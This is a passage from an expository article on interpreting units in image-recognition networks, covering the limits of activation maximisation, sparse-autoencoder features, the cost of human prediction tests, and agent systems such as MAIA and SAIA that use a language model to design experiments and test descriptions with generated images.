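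Dataset examples can be improved by showing photographs from several levels of activation, a remedy that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues attribute to Fong and Vedaldi (2018). A search could similarly target a chosen level t by minimising (a(x) − t)². But far more images produce a moderate activation than an extreme one, so the prior would have more influence on which images the search found.

A unit can also have several triggers. Nguyen and colleagues mention a face detector in CaffeNet that responds to both human and lion faces, and warn that the nine most activating photographs may show only one of a unit's triggers. Suppose one trigger produces an activation of 10 and another, equally common in natural images, produces 9. A search that finds the maximum will show only the first. If β is 1, sampling in proportion to p(x) exp(βa(x)) will show the first trigger 2.7 times as often as the second.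 If β is 5, it will show the first 148 times as often, so a handful of samples would almost certainly miss the second.

Researchers can also study something other than single neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate unrelated triggers. Its researchers and 16 people from outside the field rated examples without knowing which kind they were judging. In every layer, both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons. The ratings were based on photographs and measured how understandable the features seemed, not how well people could predict their activations.

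The opposite problem is that a picture may activate other units as much as the one under study. According to Nguyen and colleagues' survey, an image optimised for the class "hartebeest" is also likely to activate the output for "impala", a similar antelope, so it may not show what distinguishes the two. Maximising the logarithm of the class probability, as Plug and Play does, helps avoid this.

A maximising picture does not show what suppresses a unit. A unit with a ReLU outputs zero whether an image strongly inhibits it or barely fails to activate it. Borowski and colleagues avoided this problem by using the values before the ReLU. Also showing people the least activating pictures tended to improve their accuracy, and three participants said these pictures had been important to their decisions.

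### Testing a description with generated images

Asking people to make predictions is expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Some newer systems instead have a language model write a description of a unit and test the description on images made for that purpose.

*Letting the neural code speak* (2026) does this for visual neurons in macaques. A vision-language model first describes a large collection of photographs. A computer model of the neurons then finds the photographs that excite and suppress each neuron most, and the system combines the descriptions of those photographs into a hypothesis about what excites the neuron and what suppresses it. Finally, the system generates new images from the hypothesis and checks whether the modelled neuron responds as predicted.

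The last stage tests the computer model, not the animal, so it could miss an error in the model. Images generated from a description should be less likely to trigger such errors than images optimised for the model, because no search has selected them for a high predicted response.

MAIA (Rott Shaham et al., 2024) lets a language model design its own experiments on a unit in an image network. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA.

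1. The language model can request photographs that strongly activate the unit.
2. It writes a short program that generates new images from text prompts or edits existing ones, usually one to three at a time.
3. The program measures the unit's activation for each image and maps where in the image the activation occurs.
4. The language model revises its hypothesis and designs another experiment.
5. When it is confident, or after 25 rounds, it gives a description of the unit and a short label.

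*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) presents a successor called SAIA, which gives the language model more freedom in writing experiments and lets it reuse earlier results. SAIA can also describe just the regions of an image that activate the unit.

Activation maximisation selects images because they activate the unit, so its results cannot contradict the idea that the unit responds to what they show. A hypothesis also makes predictions about images chosen for other reasons, and those predictions can fail. Suppose a unit responds to any furry animal and the current hypothesis is "dogs". Every generated dog will activate the unit, and only a different animal, such as a cat, can show that the hypothesis is too narrow. If the unit responds only to dogs and the hypothesis is "furry animals", a cat reveals the mistake by failing to activate the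 unit. A system that generates only typical examples of its current hypothesis could miss both errors.

The generative model also has a different role in these tests than in a search, where it determines whatever the objective doesn't specify. In a test, the experimenter chooses what to vary and can compare two images from the same generator, so many of the generator's biases affect both equally. Editing one image keeps even more of the picture constant.

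The generator can still spoil a test by drawing the wrong thing, as FLUX.1 [schnell] did when it drew red stop signs instead of white ones. If the prompt is "a lawn mower on tarmac" and the generator puts the mower on grass, a strong activation might wrongly suggest that the unit does not need grass, so the system has to check each image before using the result. It also has to put its hypothesis into words, which is difficult if the unit detects a texture with no common name. An optimised picture can show such a texture, and the experimenter can then test it by adding it to photographs or removing it from them.
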